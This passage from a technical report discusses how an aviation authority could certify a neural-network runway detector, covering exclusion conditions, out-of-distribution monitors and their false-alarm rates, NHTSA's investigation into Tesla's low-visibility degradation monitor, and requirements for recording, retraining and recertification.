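0.1 × 0.05 × q + 0.9 × 10^-5

With q = 5% the result is about 2.6 × 10^-4, still above the limit. The exclusion works only if q is below about 1.8%, so crews have to recognise more than 98 of every 100 such landings. If runway reports are not that accurate, the authority could exclude all low-sun landings at this airport, whatever the reported runway condition. This rules out more landings, but applying it requires only the time and position.

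The rubber deposits are harder to handle because no crew can judge them from 5 km away. The airport could measure and report them, or the applicant could exclude every runway with worn markings, retrain the detector, or add a monitor that recognises the dark patches. If none of these works, the deposits remain in the domain without any warning to crews, and the authority has to assess the detector as though crews will encounter them at the worst moment.

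Asking for more evidence makes sense when a feasible result would change the decision, and the authority should name that result. For example, parallel taxiways still have no row in the table. The authority could ask for edited images with the taxiway removed and for 60 approaches spread over many airports that have one. If none of the 60 produced a wrong position, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 5% per approach. This is far above 10^-4, but it rules out a gross weakness. If removing the taxiway also leaves the output unchanged, the applicant has a reasonable case for leaving taxiways out of the table. The applicant still has to estimate the error rate from the 32,000 flights, which have to include airports with parallel taxiways in normal proportion.

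The authority should refuse approval when the system gives wrong positions in conditions that no person or monitor can detect, or when there are too many exclusions for crews to follow. It should also refuse if the applicant does not let anyone else run the final network, because it could then check neither the tests nor the explanations. If the other evidence is strong, poor heatmaps alone do not justify refusal. However, if a heatmap points to a cue that is sometimes missing, the authority has good reason to wait until someone has tested that cue.

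### Noticing that the system has left its domain

An approval with operating conditions depends on a person or system detecting when those conditions no longer hold. Comparing the sun's elevation and the reported visibility with the table is easy but not enough, because a condition can lie inside the declared domain and still be unfamiliar to the network. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the network may never have learned it from the few training images that show it. Engineers therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which includes novelty detection.

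Another option is to calculate confidence from the current conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* does this for a self-parking car. Its method feeds measurements of conditions such as fog and light into a probabilistic network that also includes uncertainty about the data and the model. The method then estimates how likely the object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

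The same paper uses decision trees to refine the domain's limits from simulated drives, and one of its published rules shows why people must check such limits. For fast driving in heavy rain, the rule accepts values of the fog attribute only up to 2,615. If the attribute is visibility in metres, as in the paper's table of conditions, the rule allows the car to drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air. The simulated drives may have contained this pattern by chance, but engineers would not want to defend the rule to an authority.

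A monitor also makes errors, and when the condition it detects is rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose a glare monitor recognises 90% of glare and raises a false alarm in 1% of other conditions (invented numbers). If glare occurs in 0.1% of flight hours, only about 8% of the alarms are real, and crews will soon learn to ignore them. Lowering the alarm rate means missing more glare. The authority should ask for the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate, both measured in the conditions where the detector fails.

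The applicant should also report how early the monitor raises its alerts, and count an alert that leaves the crew less than ten seconds as a miss. The crew takes ten seconds to notice an alert and act on it, and an aircraft on approach at 60 m/s covers 600 m in that time. If the monitor uses the same camera as the detector, one reflection can cause both to fail.

### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

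On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation into possible failures of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), driving software that needs an attentive driver who is ready to take over. NHTSA opened it after four reported crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, to assess whether the software detects reduced visibility, including from sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and responds appropriately.

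Starting in mid-2021, Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It introduced a degradation detection system as part of that change, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The system is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) reports, quoting NHTSA, that in further crashes identified through Tesla's answers, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

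NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) dates the next stage, an engineering analysis, to 18 March 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the agency has enough information to suggest a real and significant problem. It is not a finding of a defect. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and started from nine incidents, one of them fatal, with six more crashes under review. It will assess whether the monitor detects poor visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

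Nine incidents do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor worked. Even the number of crashes is uncertain. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Before a product goes on sale, an authority that wants to learn from its failures in service has to settle what the manufacturer will record.

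The inquiry also shows how a software update complicates the evidence. Tesla began developing a new version of the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the new version might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a crash is evidence against the old monitor or the new one.

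NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). A Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), gives 12 August as the deadline for Tesla's reply and says the inquiry covers a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that account is right, NHTSA is examining whether drivers notice the alert as well as whether the monitor raises it. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

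### Records and retraining

The runway detector's approval should specify that the aircraft records the images, the detector's output, the monitor's alerts and the exact software version. Investigators can then compute any explanation afterwards on the same network. This is better than storing a heatmap for each output, because a heatmap method that takes about 70 seconds per image cannot keep up with ten frames per second, and a stored heatmap limits investigators to one method and one choice of settings.

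The recorder should keep every approach with an alert, a missed runway or a disagreement with the surveyed coordinates. It should also keep a random sample of uneventful approaches, because some wrong positions trigger no alert. Engineers can then compare the heatmaps from each season with those from the approval. If a new group of heatmaps appears, they can investigate it before an accident happens.

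Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on it. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that defines how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its effects and correct the problem. For the runway detector, the applicant could agree that if it gives two wrong positions on wet runways within a month, its use on all wet runways is suspended until engineers have found the cause. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand avoids a dispute about it while the detector is in service.

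Retraining changes the network, so the earlier explanations and failure rates no longer describe the product. Levy and Perl also require a new certificate, with the same δ and ε, after every material update or change of domain. The applicant has to repeat both the old test and the search for shortcuts and failure regions, because the old test covers only the old weaknesses. For example, if the retrained detector copes with glare but now relies on the colour of the grass beside the runway, a test with the same disturbances may not reveal the new shortcut.

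Engineers can run the new network on the images from the 32,000 flights without repeating the flights, because the crews never saw the detector's output and so it did not influence the recorded approaches. At 1,000 frames per approach and one megabyte per frame, storing the images takes 32 terabytes, which is affordable. The images are valid test data only if nobody used them to train the network or to choose between versions of it. An applicant who uses the most interesting failures from these flights to correct the detector needs new flights to measure the result.

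| Change after approval | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Faithfulness checks, searches for shortcuts and failure regions, miss rates, and the hours test on unused recordings |
| New camera or lens | The same work on images from the new hardware |
| New operator or airport | Share of flight hours in each cell, coverage, and accuracy of the reports on which exclusions depend |
| New monitor threshold | False alarms, missed conditions and warning time |
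| New alert design | Tests of whether crews notice the alert and respond in time |
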